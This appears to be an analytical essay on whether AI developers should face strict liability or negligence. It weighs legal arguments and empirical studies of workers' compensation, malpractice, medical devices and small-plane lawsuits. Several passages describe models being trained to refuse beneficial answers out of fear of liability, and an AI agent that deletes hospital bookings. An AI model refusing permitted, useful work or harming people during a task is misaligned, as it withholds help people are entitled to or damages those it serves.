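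Strict liability can also encourage too much use. Shavell describes someone who buys a power lawn mower and mows carefully. If the manufacturer has to pay for any accident, the owner has no reason to mow less often. Similarly, a hospital that always does its check and gets compensated for any harm has little reason to keep the agent away from its most sensitive systems.

When the injurer and the victim are strangers, no liability rule based on the victim's losses and on how careful each side was can lead both to choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss and they can't both do so. Strict liability is the better choice when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. Shavell thinks this helps explain why the law applies it to explosives and wild animals, where the injurer is doing something unusual and the victims are just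 going about their lives. That description of victims fits patients waiting for a scan well, but not the hospital that chose to install the agent.

### Can negligence law reach the decision to release a model?

In Shavell's model, negligence fails to control the activity level because it is hard to judge, so courts leave it out of the standard of care. A court would have to decide how many miles someone ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether releasing a dangerous AI model is an activity-level decision of this kind.

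In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some AI failures come from behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent. The developer may have taken every known precaution, so there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that if a lab isn't confident a system is safe, liability should make it wait, perhaps six months, for better tools to understand what goes on inside the system.

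Ramakrishnan thinks this gets negligence law wrong. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can be described as too much activity or as a lack of care in the business of releasing models, and the second description may be more natural. Even if a court calls it activity, the court can still find the release negligent. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, the judge Lord Reid said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

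Ramakrishnan thinks that judges would excuse the truck driver's scenic detour because society accepts this kind of risk from drivers, but that society does not similarly tolerate the release of a dangerous AI system. Juries would probably be unsympathetic too. Judges instruct jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, without mentioning the economists' distinction between care and activity. A developer that argued it had no way to reduce the risk would invite punitive damages.

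Ramakrishnan has the better argument on the law. A court will nearly always be able to point to a precaution the developer could have taken, such as waiting or releasing the model to a few users first. But Lord Reid's remark shows only that a court can condemn an activity. The cricket club won the case because the chance of hitting someone was so small. Ramakrishnan's observation that developers don't defend themselves by calling a failure unpreventable is also fairly weak evidence, because the lawsuits so far are mostly about chatbots and vulnerable users, where a developer can say it took obvious precautions.

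Weil's argument looks better as a prediction about what developers will do. Suppose releasing a model would earn the developer 90, which is also the release's total benefit to society, and cause 100 of expected harm to bystanders that no known safeguard would reduce. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose 10 and wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, it would hold back only if it thought a court might find that the expected harm exceeded the benefit. That would be easy to see if the benefit were 10, but it is harder to see when the benefit is 90 and, as in a real case, both numbers are uncertain.

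Strict liability can also give a developer more reason than negligence does to delay a release. Suppose the release is worth 150, and waiting six months would cost the developer 20 but cut the expected harm from 100 to 50. A strictly liable developer would wait, because spending 20 would save it 50. Under negligence, it would have the same reason to wait only if it expected a court to decide, years later, that releasing in March instead of September was careless. A general counsel probably wouldn't advise giving up six months of sales on that basis.

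Ramakrishnan proposes a way to narrow the gap. If an AI model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury could infer negligence from the behaviour alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful. Developers would then pay for many failures they might otherwise have explained away. The more often juries inferred negligence, the closer the rule would come to strict liability, though a developer with a good explanation could still avoid paying.

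### Misuse, and benefits the developer can't charge for

All of this assumes that the developer's earnings reflect its model's value to society. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that they often don't. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit, so it may hold back products that do more good than harm.

The problem is most obvious when people misuse a model. Ramakrishnan imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that makes email so efficient that a criminal can send malware to many more people. A rule that made developers strictly liable for everything their models helped cause would cover both cases, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept it.

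Sometimes the developer could hardly have affected the outcome. If a university carelessly retrains a good model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis, making the original developer pay for the harm mainly raises the price of the model. The developer could choose its customers more carefully, but it would have had no particular reason to suspect the university. This problem is worse for general-purpose models because people can use and modify them in so many ways, which also makes the risks hard to insure.

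The objection also applies to ordinary answers. Suppose a user asks a model how to find a flaw in a piece of software. The answer is worth 10 to everyone who benefits, including those whose software becomes safer, but the developer earns only 2. A few people will misuse the answer, and the expected harm is 5. Society gains from the answer, but a strictly liable developer would lose 3, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer could let the model answer without owing damages if a court would agree that the answer was justified. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about safe doses of common medicines, where fear of liability could make a model "clam up" far too often.

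The developer that refuses is more careful in one sense, because its model does less harm. But it also withholds 10 units of benefit to avoid 5 units of harm.

Weil and Shavell would deal with this through subsidies. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that strict liability combined with subsidies is in principle the right response to an activity that benefits outsiders, and that negligence isn't. If the government paid the developer 8 for the answer, the developer would take in 10 and pay out 5. In theory, it would then answer the question and still have a reason to reduce the misuse. Ramakrishnan points out that the payment would have to depend on particular answers. A general grant would make the developer richer, but it would still lose 3 by giving this answer. It's hard to imagine a government agency pricing millions of individual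 answers, so the objection still holds in practice.

Weil also replies that if developers can cut the risk substantially without losing much of the benefit, liability will mostly push them to do that. Suppose that asking users to verify their identity costs the developer 0.5 per answer and cuts the expected harm from 5 to 1. The developer would then earn 2 and pay 1.5, so it would answer, and more safely than before. The effect of liability therefore depends heavily on how cheaply developers can tell good users from bad ones. They might be able to do this cheaply for specialised hacking tools, but probably not for help with writing emails.

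This suggests a narrower rule. Strict liability could apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen, while negligence covers general ones. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be hard to decide which abilities qualify. If carrying out a large cyberattack without human help counts as abnormally dangerous, it isn't clear whether finding flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, should count too. A court would have to compare risks and benefits to draw the line, much as it does under negligence. And a model that finds flaws may help defenders more than attackers, especially once attackers can get similar models elsewhere.

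American courts would have other difficulties with the narrower rule. They have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items, such as guns, strictly liable for what buyers do with them. Under the American Law Institute's latest summary of tort law, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous, so the rule might stop applying as powerful models spread. Shavell thinks the requirement that the activity be uncommon is a mistake. The economic argument supports him, since a harmful activity does no less harm to its victims when more companies take it up. Legislatures could drop the requirement.

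Under the strict liability bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), coverage depends mainly on the size of the harm. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. The programming student who robs one wallet would be far below the threshold, so the bill excludes most of the everyday cases that worry Ramakrishnan.

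It doesn't avoid all of them. The bill also counts harm over any twelve-month period, so many small misuses of a useful ability might add up to a catastrophe, depending on how courts grouped them. Above the threshold, the developer would pay even if the model had no defect, although no company could pay for some harms of that size. The bill exempts deployers and users from its strict liability but leaves existing negligence claims in place, so victims might still be able to sue a careless user. The developer of a model that anyone can download would be liable for five years, but only for reasonably foreseeable harm. Courts would then have to decide what the developer should have foreseen, a kind of judgement that supporters of strict liability hope to avoid.

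## Have companies become safer when the law made them pay?

Employers seem to have become safer when the law made them pay for injuries. Most studies of doctors and hospitals find no link between the threat of lawsuits and the quality of care. Medical device makers appear to have built safer products after large lawsuits, but they launched fewer products while the lawsuits lasted.

Researchers can rarely observe how careful a company is, so they count the injuries that care should prevent. The more convincing studies compare places where the law changed with places where it stayed the same. Even in these studies, whatever led legislators to change the law may also affect the number of injuries.

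### Employers and job deaths

American employers pay for injuries at work whether or not they were careless. Under workers' compensation, they cover medical care and part of the lost wages, and in exchange the worker usually can't sue them. Employers buy insurance for this, and a large employer with many accidents pays a higher premium than one with few. Workers' compensation resembles full developer liability more than most American injury law does, in that neither depends on fault.

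*Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) combined a 1982 national household survey with new government data on deaths at work. Benefits vary from state to state, so the two economists could estimate how death rates change when employers have to pay more. They calculated that without workers' compensation, death rates would be more than 20% higher.

Generous benefits might also make workers less careful, but the employers' extra precautions seem to have outweighed any such effect. Deaths are a good measure here because nobody can exaggerate a death the way they might exaggerate back pain. Workers also accepted lower wages in return for better benefits, so employers didn't bear the whole cost, but they could still save on premiums by preventing accidents.

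The 20% figure is an extrapolation, because every state had workers' compensation in 1982. The economists had to infer what would happen without it by comparing more and less generous versions. States with generous benefits may also have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they inspected workplaces.

Like an AI developer, an employer controls the hazard and knows it better than outsiders do. But large employers have enough accidents for an insurer to track their record, and workers' compensation pays fixed benefits, with nothing for pain and suffering. The study is therefore decent evidence for making developers pay, even when they aren't at fault, for frequent, modest harms, such as an AI agent repeatedly deleting hospital bookings. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters or unlimited damages.

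### Doctors who became harder to sue

Medicine has the most studies because American states have changed their malpractice laws often. Many have capped "non-economic damages", which compensate patients for pain and suffering. A cap reduces what a careless doctor or hospital can owe, so if liability deters carelessness, more patients should get hurt after a state adopts one.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found some evidence that hospitals become less safe when the law limits what they must pay for malpractice. They studied Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which all capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an earlier version for the online journal Jotwell, reports that they compared these states with 26 that had no new cap. Preventable injuries in hospitals rose by 10% to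 15% in the states with caps. The rise was gradual, and deaths did not noticeably increase.

The study relied on hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. Zabinski and Black also accept that some other change in health care could have caused the rise, although the results were similar across the five states.

The result is a little surprising, because malpractice law makes individual doctors pay for so few of their mistakes. Engstrom notes in Jotwell that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue. Insurers usually pay the successful claims, and they rarely raise a doctor's premium afterwards. Being sued still takes up a doctor's time, causes stress and damages their reputation. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, note that every malpractice payment made for a doctor is recorded in a national database that hospitals can search.

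Hospitals may have a clearer financial reason to take care. Black, Wagner and Zabinski (2017), in *The Association between Patient Safety Indicators and Medical Malpractice Risk*, found that hospitals in Florida and Texas could reduce their malpractice payouts by improving safety. Deterrence requires this connection, since a company gains little from extra care if it gets sued just as often.

Most other studies haven't found that liability improves care. Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 of them in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020). Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found one either, but five of the 12 studies of other measures, such as injuries and patient satisfaction, found a link in at least some analyses.

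*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, warned that the review's method may have made an effect harder to find. The reviewers grouped studies of legal changes, some of them subtle, with studies of insurance premiums and past claims. Doctors also tend to have an incomplete understanding of the law, so they may not react when it changes. And bad hospitals attract more lawsuits, so the studies of premiums and claims could miss any improvement that lawsuits cause.

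A more recent review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), drew on more than 100 pieces of evidence and reached a similar conclusion, that caps generally don't worsen patients' outcomes. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the work, but the review gives only the two economists' own views. They caution that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one.

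#### Patients who cannot sue at all

A cap on damages only reduces what a doctor might owe. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied active-duty service members, who had no right to sue over careless treatment in American military hospitals. Their families could sue, and so could service members treated in civilian hospitals. The study compared these groups and used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which changed where patients went for treatment.

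Frakes and Gruber found that spending on hospital stays was 5% lower when patients couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to patients, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*. This suggests that some of the extra care under liability was "defensive medicine", such as tests that protect the doctor from a lawsuit but do little for the patient.

The study's main weakness is that many service members are young and fit, so bad outcomes are rare and a small increase would be hard to detect. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that more precautions mean more safety. An AI developer worried about lawsuits could add warnings, paperwork and refusals without making its model much safer.

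The standards courts set for doctors may affect care more than the amount of money at stake. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found evidence that care may improve when the law begins holding doctors to higher clinical standards. They found no sign that care got worse after states capped damages. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. If the same is true of AI, a demanding negligence standard could make the least careful developers more careful, but it might have little effect on the most careful ones.

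### Paying for someone else's mistake

The second part of "full" responsibility is paying for the whole loss even when others contributed to it, and the best evidence on this comes from research on childbirth. Many states have limited joint and several liability, the rule that lets a patient collect full damages from either the doctor or the hospital. Under the reforms that Currie and MacLeod studied, a defendant could owe the whole loss only if it was responsible for at least half of the harm.

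They expected this reform to have the opposite effect to a cap. A cap makes a doctor's own mistakes cheaper, whereas limiting joint liability ties what doctors pay more closely to their own mistakes, because they can rely less on the hospital to pay and are less likely to have to pay for a nurse's error.

Currie and MacLeod used a 10% sample of birth records from 1989 to 2001 in American states that changed their laws. They compared births in the same counties before and after each change and allowed for different trends in each state.

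| Legal change | Caesarean sections | Preventable complications |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | About 5% more | About 6% more |
| Limit on joint and several liability | About 7% fewer | About 13% fewer |

When doctors fear lawsuits less, they may do more Caesareans because the operation pays better and takes less of their time. Neither change affected complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, which makes it more likely that the law changed how doctors behaved. Courts also struck down some of the reforms on constitutional grounds unrelated to what was happening in delivery rooms, which supports the same conclusion.

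But the reforms had no effect on newborns' health scores. States also tended to pass several at once, which makes their effects hard to separate, and the estimate for caps changes considerably when the economists test caps alone. Later studies of caps and Caesareans disagree. The result for joint liability has held up better. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings of better obstetric outcomes after such reforms, three of no effect and none of worse outcomes.

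This does not mean that full liability would make the developer careless. A doctor who shares liability with a hospital can escape some of the cost of a mistake. If the developer pays for everything, the deployer and the user can escape the cost of their mistakes, but the developer can't. Letting the developer recover their shares from them might not fully solve this, because defendants generally had the same right under joint liability, and limiting joint liability still seems to have made a difference.

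### Do manufacturers need lawsuits to make safe products?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that manufacturers often have strong enough reasons to make their products safe even without the threat of lawsuits. Customers avoid products with a reputation for hurting people, and regulators set safety standards for many goods, so liability may add little for widely sold products. In their reading, studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine give little sign that lawsuits had improved safety.

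They also think the system is very expensive. They estimate that getting a dollar to an injured person costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. These costs raise prices, so people may buy too little of a useful product. Many injured people also have health insurance, which makes compensation from the manufacturer less valuable.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) argue in reply that studies of a few products are too little evidence for such broad doubts, and that Polinsky and Shavell understate what liability contributes to safety. They also object to treating a damages award as a clumsy form of insurance. In their view, product liability lets people hold accountable the company that wronged them, which has value even if it deters nobody.

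Polinsky and Shavell were right to ask for better evidence, but a study that finds no improvement in safety may have failed to detect one. Their argument that market pressure and regulation already make companies careful is also weaker for AI. Market pressure is weak when a model harms a bystander, such as a patient whose scan disappears, and American lawmakers are still arguing about basic safety rules. By Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning, liability should matter more where customers and regulators put less pressure on companies to be careful.

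Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 through waves of product liability lawsuits. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reports of problems than earlier ones, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. During the lawsuits, companies also shifted their patenting towards safety.

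The economists didn't know how many patients used each device, so fewer reports could mean fewer users, although fewer users alone wouldn't explain why a smaller share of reports involved serious harm. Doctors may also have stopped using the devices on their sickest patients. The patent results avoid these problems, but a patent that mentions safety doesn't guarantee a safer device.

The study also shows that lawsuits can depend on regulators. From 1999 to 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies report problems with some devices to a database that it did not publish. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden ones did not. Liability for devices therefore worked partly because a regulator collected and published the evidence, whereas Polinsky and Shavell treat regulation as a reason to need liability less. A rule that made AI developers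 pay for harm might do little if nobody outside the company could learn what had gone wrong.

### Liability and new products

In theory, liability could lead companies to invent less, as its critics worry, or to invent more. Higher expected damages make a new product less profitable, but they also make a safer design more valuable.

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by the two economists who studied job deaths, looked at large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Higher liability costs were associated with more research spending when those costs were low or moderate, but with less when they were very high. The paper estimated that liability raised the average company's research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

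The weakness is that they compared different companies at roughly the same time. A company that makes new and risky products may spend a lot on both research and insurance, even if neither causes the other. But a later study by Galasso and Luo (2017), which followed changes in state law, is consistent with their finding. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) recounts that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' liability. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits probably have less reason to buy safer equipment.

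These findings somewhat support the argument that liability encourages safety research. They don't show that strict liability does this better than negligence, because doctors face a negligence rule and American product liability mixes the two.

Actual lawsuits have a different effect from the general risk of being sued. In the study of 45 device companies, Galasso and Luo found that a company being sued became about 40% less likely to seek FDA approval for a new device in the affected category. The drop was about half as large for other companies that sold the same kind of device. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and the rate of new devices returned to its earlier level around the second year after the lawsuits ended. The slowdown did not spread to the companies' other products.

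Part of the delay may come from lawyers, who advise caution about redesigning a device during a lawsuit because the people suing may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. This incentive to wait would be bad for AI, where a developer can fix a safeguard in weeks. But a developer that keeps selling a model with a known flaw also risks more lawsuits.

Liability could also lead to more deaths by making useful products more expensive. Rubin and Shepherd studied accidental deaths other than road deaths in American states between 1981 and 2000. They found fewer deaths where states had capped damages for pain and suffering or limited product liability, and they estimated that all the legal reforms together were associated with 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, and that people may take more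 care themselves.

I would be cautious about the study's total, because accidental deaths include many falls and drownings in which no manufacturer played a part. Also, one of the reforms studied, a change in how courts treat payments from the victim's own insurance, was associated with more deaths. The study is still a good reason to count the products people can no longer get or afford.

### When a supplier stops selling

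The closest parallel to an AI developer with many deployers may be DuPont, which supplied a plastic used in artificial jaw joints. Its customer Vitek was the leading American maker of these joints in the 1980s. Vitek's joints began to break apart inside patients, and the company went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had far more money.

Each artificial jaw joint contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars in total from selling it. It won every case that went to trial, but defending itself took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Patients with silicone breast implants were suing material suppliers at around the same time. DuPont, Dow Chemical and others stopped supplying makers of permanent implants, including makers of implants that had nothing to do with jaws or breasts. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers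 said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants might themselves have put inventors off. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for the other devices. Patents for the plastics did not fall noticeably.

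Patents might also have fallen because patients became wary of implants in general. To check this, the economists compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. American patents fell relative to foreign ones, so the loss of suppliers probably explains much of the decline. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure leaves out any injuries patients avoided because the devices never existed.

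The economists explain the withdrawal with a simple pricing model that also applies to AI. Suppose a developer offers an AI system to many medical software firms, and the highest prices the firms would pay are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If supplying the system costs nothing, the developer earns most by charging 50, and half of the firms buy. If each sale also brings 40 in expected damages and legal costs, the best price is 70, and only 30% buy. Once those costs reach 100, no sale is worthwhile at any price, and the developer leaves the medical market. It can still sell to banks and shops, so its own research barely suffers, but the medical firms and their patients lose the product.

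Galasso and Luo say this could happen in AI. They think the danger is greatest when harm is hard to predict and the firms that build on the supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt. Many start-ups that build tools on someone else's model fit both conditions. If they can't pay damages, a wealthy supplier becomes the obvious company to sue.

But an AI developer has more control over the final product than DuPont did. DuPont could do little to make a jaw joint safer, so the threat of lawsuits mostly gave it a reason to leave the market. A developer can test its model on medical tasks, retrain it and restrict what it does. Many developers also earn much of their income from other businesses, so they are unlikely to stop selling to businesses altogether. They would be more likely to drop dangerous uses that earn little, which might include some valuable ones in hospitals.

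In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers that played no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered gradually, starting four or five years later. DuPont had been winning its cases before the exemption, so the fear of years in court was enough to drive suppliers away. Full liability for AI developers would go further, because they would often lose their cases as well as spend years in court.

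### Would liability slow software down?

Dean Ball makes a wider version of this argument in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Software companies have mostly escaped tort claims, partly because their contracts tell customers to accept the product as is. American courts stopped enforcing such terms for physical products decades ago. Ball credits software with much of America's growth over the past twenty years and warns that liability could bring its "dynamism to a dramatic halt". He lists Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media as innovations that had some protection from lawsuits.

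Ball doesn't want AI developers to escape all responsibility. He doubts that a small business with no technical expertise should bear every risk of an AI system, and he isn't sure that the old protection for software should last for AI.

His examples show that protected industries can thrive, but not that they would have failed without protection. Congress may simply protect industries it already considers valuable. Medical devices are a counterexample, since companies kept inventing them despite thousands of lawsuits.

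In a reply to another critic, Kevin Frazier, Weil calls the fear of lost innovation overstated. He argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, developers will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for the harm it does. Weil also thinks that the aim should be innovation that does more good than harm, and that making developers pay for harm helps select for it.

This is a good answer for AI as a whole, and the evidence on research spending mostly supports it, but it is less convincing for particular uses. Implants were extremely valuable to patients, but DuPont received only five cents a joint, so it left the market. Liability seems most likely to remove useful products when the company that pays for the harm earns very little from the benefit. A developer that charges a bank for an agent is in a much better position to bear liability than one that gives its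 model away to medical researchers.

### How well the evidence fits AI

None of these industries is a close match for AI development, though each has something in common with it.

| Setting | Main similarity to AI development | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | They pay without fault for a hazard they control | Accidents are frequent and payments are limited |
| Doctors | Outsiders find it hard to judge their work | They are insured individuals who pay only for negligence |
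| Device makers | They design complex products and sell them widely | A regulator reviews many products before sale |
| Material suppliers | Many industries depend on one general-purpose product | They can do little to make the final product safer |

The evidence on device makers is the most useful for predicting how careful a developer would be, because these companies can redesign what they sell. It moderately supports the idea that lawsuits lead to safer products. There are more studies of doctors, and some are better designed, but insurance and professional ethics make doctors a poor stand-in for a technology company, so I give the mostly negative results of those studies less weight. The implant study is good evidence that suppliers can withdraw, and it applies best to risky uses that bring a developer little money.

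Only the study of job deaths tests a rule that makes companies pay even when they are not at fault, and that rule limits the payments. No study here tests all three parts of full developer liability together.

None of these studies covers AI developers either. It is too early to compare injuries before and after the new European rules. Even with more time, researchers would have trouble finding a comparison group. Zabinski and Black could compare hospitals in Texas with hospitals in states that had no new cap. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they sell much the same model everywhere. If New Jersey made chatbot companies strictly liable, a developer would be unlikely to train a separate model for Pennsylvania.

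## Do users take less care when the maker pays?

In the economic model, a hospital that recovers all its losses stops checking its AI agent. Real users seem to take less care when someone else pays, though they usually don't stop entirely. The best evidence comes from American owners of small planes, who in 1994 lost the right to sue manufacturers over most accidents in older aircraft. Those aircraft then had roughly 11% to 14% fewer accidents.

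### How owners of old planes lost the right to sue

*Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) reports that product liability costs for American makers of small planes rose from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million in 1992. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 but still spent almost $25 million a year on lawsuits, at least one of them over a 47-year-old plane. Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

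Many of these lawsuits had little to do with how the plane was built. According to the aviation site AVweb, about three quarters of aircraft accidents are attributed to the pilot, yet many of the people suing manufacturers are heirs of the pilots who made the mistake. AOPA, the main association of American private pilots, describes a case in which a drunk pilot crashed a Cessna. Cessna and several suppliers faced a $4.5 million claim and settled it for $50,000 after four years.

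The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most claims against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. But a replacement part started its own 18-year period, people on the ground could still sue, and a manufacturer lost its protection if it had hidden safety information from the aviation regulator. Pilots' associations lobbied hard for the act, although their members were giving up the right to sue. Rodriguez cites testimony that 92% of pilots supported it, because they thought lawsuits were making planes expensive and holding back better technology.

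### A test of owners and pilots alone

A change in liability usually affects makers and users at once, so it's hard to tell whose behaviour changed the number of accidents. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, saw that the 1994 act avoided this problem. The manufacturers had sold the affected planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to improve them. If accidents in those planes fell, it was probably because owners and pilots had become more careful.

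The two economists followed a random sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003. They compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the act, and adjusted for each plane's age, model and year of manufacture. The chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 accidents a year per 1,000 planes. In the published version, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) put the fall at about 13.6%, and Tabarrok repeats that figure in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

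They also analyzed just the years after 1994, when planes kept turning 18 and losing their cover. The chance of an accident fell by about 11.5% when a plane lost its cover. When the economists reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the act in 1987, the effect disappeared. A comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes showed a drop of about 16%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

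Helland and Tabarrok used surveys of flying and crash records to find out what pilots did differently. Pilots who crash are probably less careful than average, so the economists gave most weight to crashes that officials blamed on weather alone.

| Behaviour | Change when manufacturers stopped being liable |
|---|---|
| Share of flying hours at night | About 67% lower |
| Share of planes still in active use | About 5% lower |
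| Average hours flown | No clear change |
| Plane inspected in the past year | About 14 percentage points higher |
| Pilot filed a flight plan | About 13 percentage points higher |
| Crew wore seat belts | About 5 percentage points higher |
| Pilot up to date with the required flight review | No clear change |

The overall fall of 11% to 14% is more believable than the detailed results, some of which look too large. It's hard to believe that losing the right to sue a manufacturer would cut night flying by two thirds, and the survey covered only two years after the act. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell, and the results implied that they had almost vanished, which the economists themselves don't believe. Their estimate that the act prevented 58 deaths a year assumes that fatal crashes fell as much as other accidents. In the 2012 version, both minor and major accidents fell when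 no mechanical failure was involved, as they should if pilots flew more carefully.

#### Would a pilot really care about a lawsuit?

Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013) objects that a pilot who takes risks despite the danger of dying seems unlikely to start wearing a seat belt because his family can no longer sue Cessna. The family usually brought the lawsuit, so the pilot wouldn't have received the money anyway.

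This is a good objection to the idea that pilots were calculating the value of a future lawsuit, but pilots aren't the only people who can prevent a crash. Companies owned about 28% of the planes in the sample. Once the manufacturer was protected, a passenger's family had more reason to sue the owner, the repair shop or the rental firm. Rodriguez reports that lawyers turned to repair shops and rental firms, and that insurance rates for some of them tripled. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from mechanics and insurers.

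If so, the study's findings apply more to organisations than to individuals. A hospital that knows it will have to pay may well insist on backups, but a nurse who uses the same agent for five minutes probably won't think about liability.

Another possibility is that the industry's revival made old planes safer by bringing better parts onto the market. That might explain a drop in 1994. But better parts should also have helped 17-year-old planes, so this doesn't easily explain why accidents fell as planes turned 18 in later years.

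The study does not address whether liability had made manufacturers design planes more carefully. Helland and Tabarrok also warn against assuming that other consumers would react the same way, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots get a lot of safety information. Unlike pilots, who know what a flight plan is for, many people who use an AI agent would have no idea which precautions to take.

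The closest AI parallel is a model that people download and run themselves, because the developer can no longer change it. A developer that hosts its own model can still fix it, so ending its liability would also remove a reason to fix it.

### Old planes that stayed in the air

In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) found another way liability led to accidents in the same industry. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews estimate that this cut sales of new planes by 90%, so the average plane in use got older. They calculate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often and kill more of their occupants.

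Rodriguez reports that the accident rate fell over this period, from 10.67 per 100,000 flying hours in 1983 to 6.56 in 2002. The claim is that it would have fallen further with a younger fleet. Liability also kept some safer technology off the market. The parts maker Unison had developed an electronic ignition system by the mid-1980s but held it back, partly because a better system might have made its existing product look unsafe in court. It released an electronic ignition after the 1994 act passed.

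Nelson and Drews's estimate may blame too much of the collapse in sales on liability. There were also recessions, a luxury tax, a falling number of pilots and a glut of planes left over from the late 1970s. If liability caused only half of the collapse, it caused only part of the extra accidents. But liability was probably a major cause of the collapse. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) called its cost the most significant obstacle to rebuilding the industry, and Cessna opened a new factory for single-engine planes two years after the act.

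The two studies are compatible. Helland and Tabarrok compared planes of the same model and allowed for age, so an older fleet doesn't fully explain their result. Nelson and Drews measured the effect of age itself, which can occur even if no one flies carelessly. Liability seems to have kept old planes flying, both because it made new planes too expensive and because an old plane still came with the right to sue its maker. When that right ended, owners retired more of their old planes.

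The price effect could matter for AI too. If full developer liability made a well-supported agent expensive, a small clinic might keep using an outdated one, or build its own from a free model and test it badly. The developer's product would be safer, but fewer people would use it.

### Miners, factory workers and drivers

Most American states introduced workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921. Higher payments to injured workers gave employers more reason to prevent accidents but gave workers less. In coal mining, the effect on workers seems to have been larger. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes an earlier study by Fishback of the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930. Death rates in the mines were about 28% higher under workers' compensation and about 20% higher under earlier laws that had made it easier for workers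 to sue.

The explanation lies in how miners worked. Mines paid them by the ton, so a miner earned more if he finished loading his car before setting new props under the roof. If the roof fell on him, he would probably have received little or nothing under the old negligence rules, because his own carelessness counted against him. Under workers' compensation, he or his family would be paid. The employer could have stopped the practice only by constantly sending supervisors around remote parts of the mine, and paying the claims was cheaper.

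In factories, deaths from machinery seem to have fallen after the same kind of law, although a later reanalysis found a smaller effect that might have been due to chance. A foreman could watch many workers at once, and a guard over a blade protected even a careless worker. The apparent fall fits Viscusi and Moore's modern study of job deaths, in which employers' precautions outweighed any carelessness by workers. Fishback and Kantor can't rule out that coal mines reported deaths better under the new laws, but their explanation accounts for the results in both industries.

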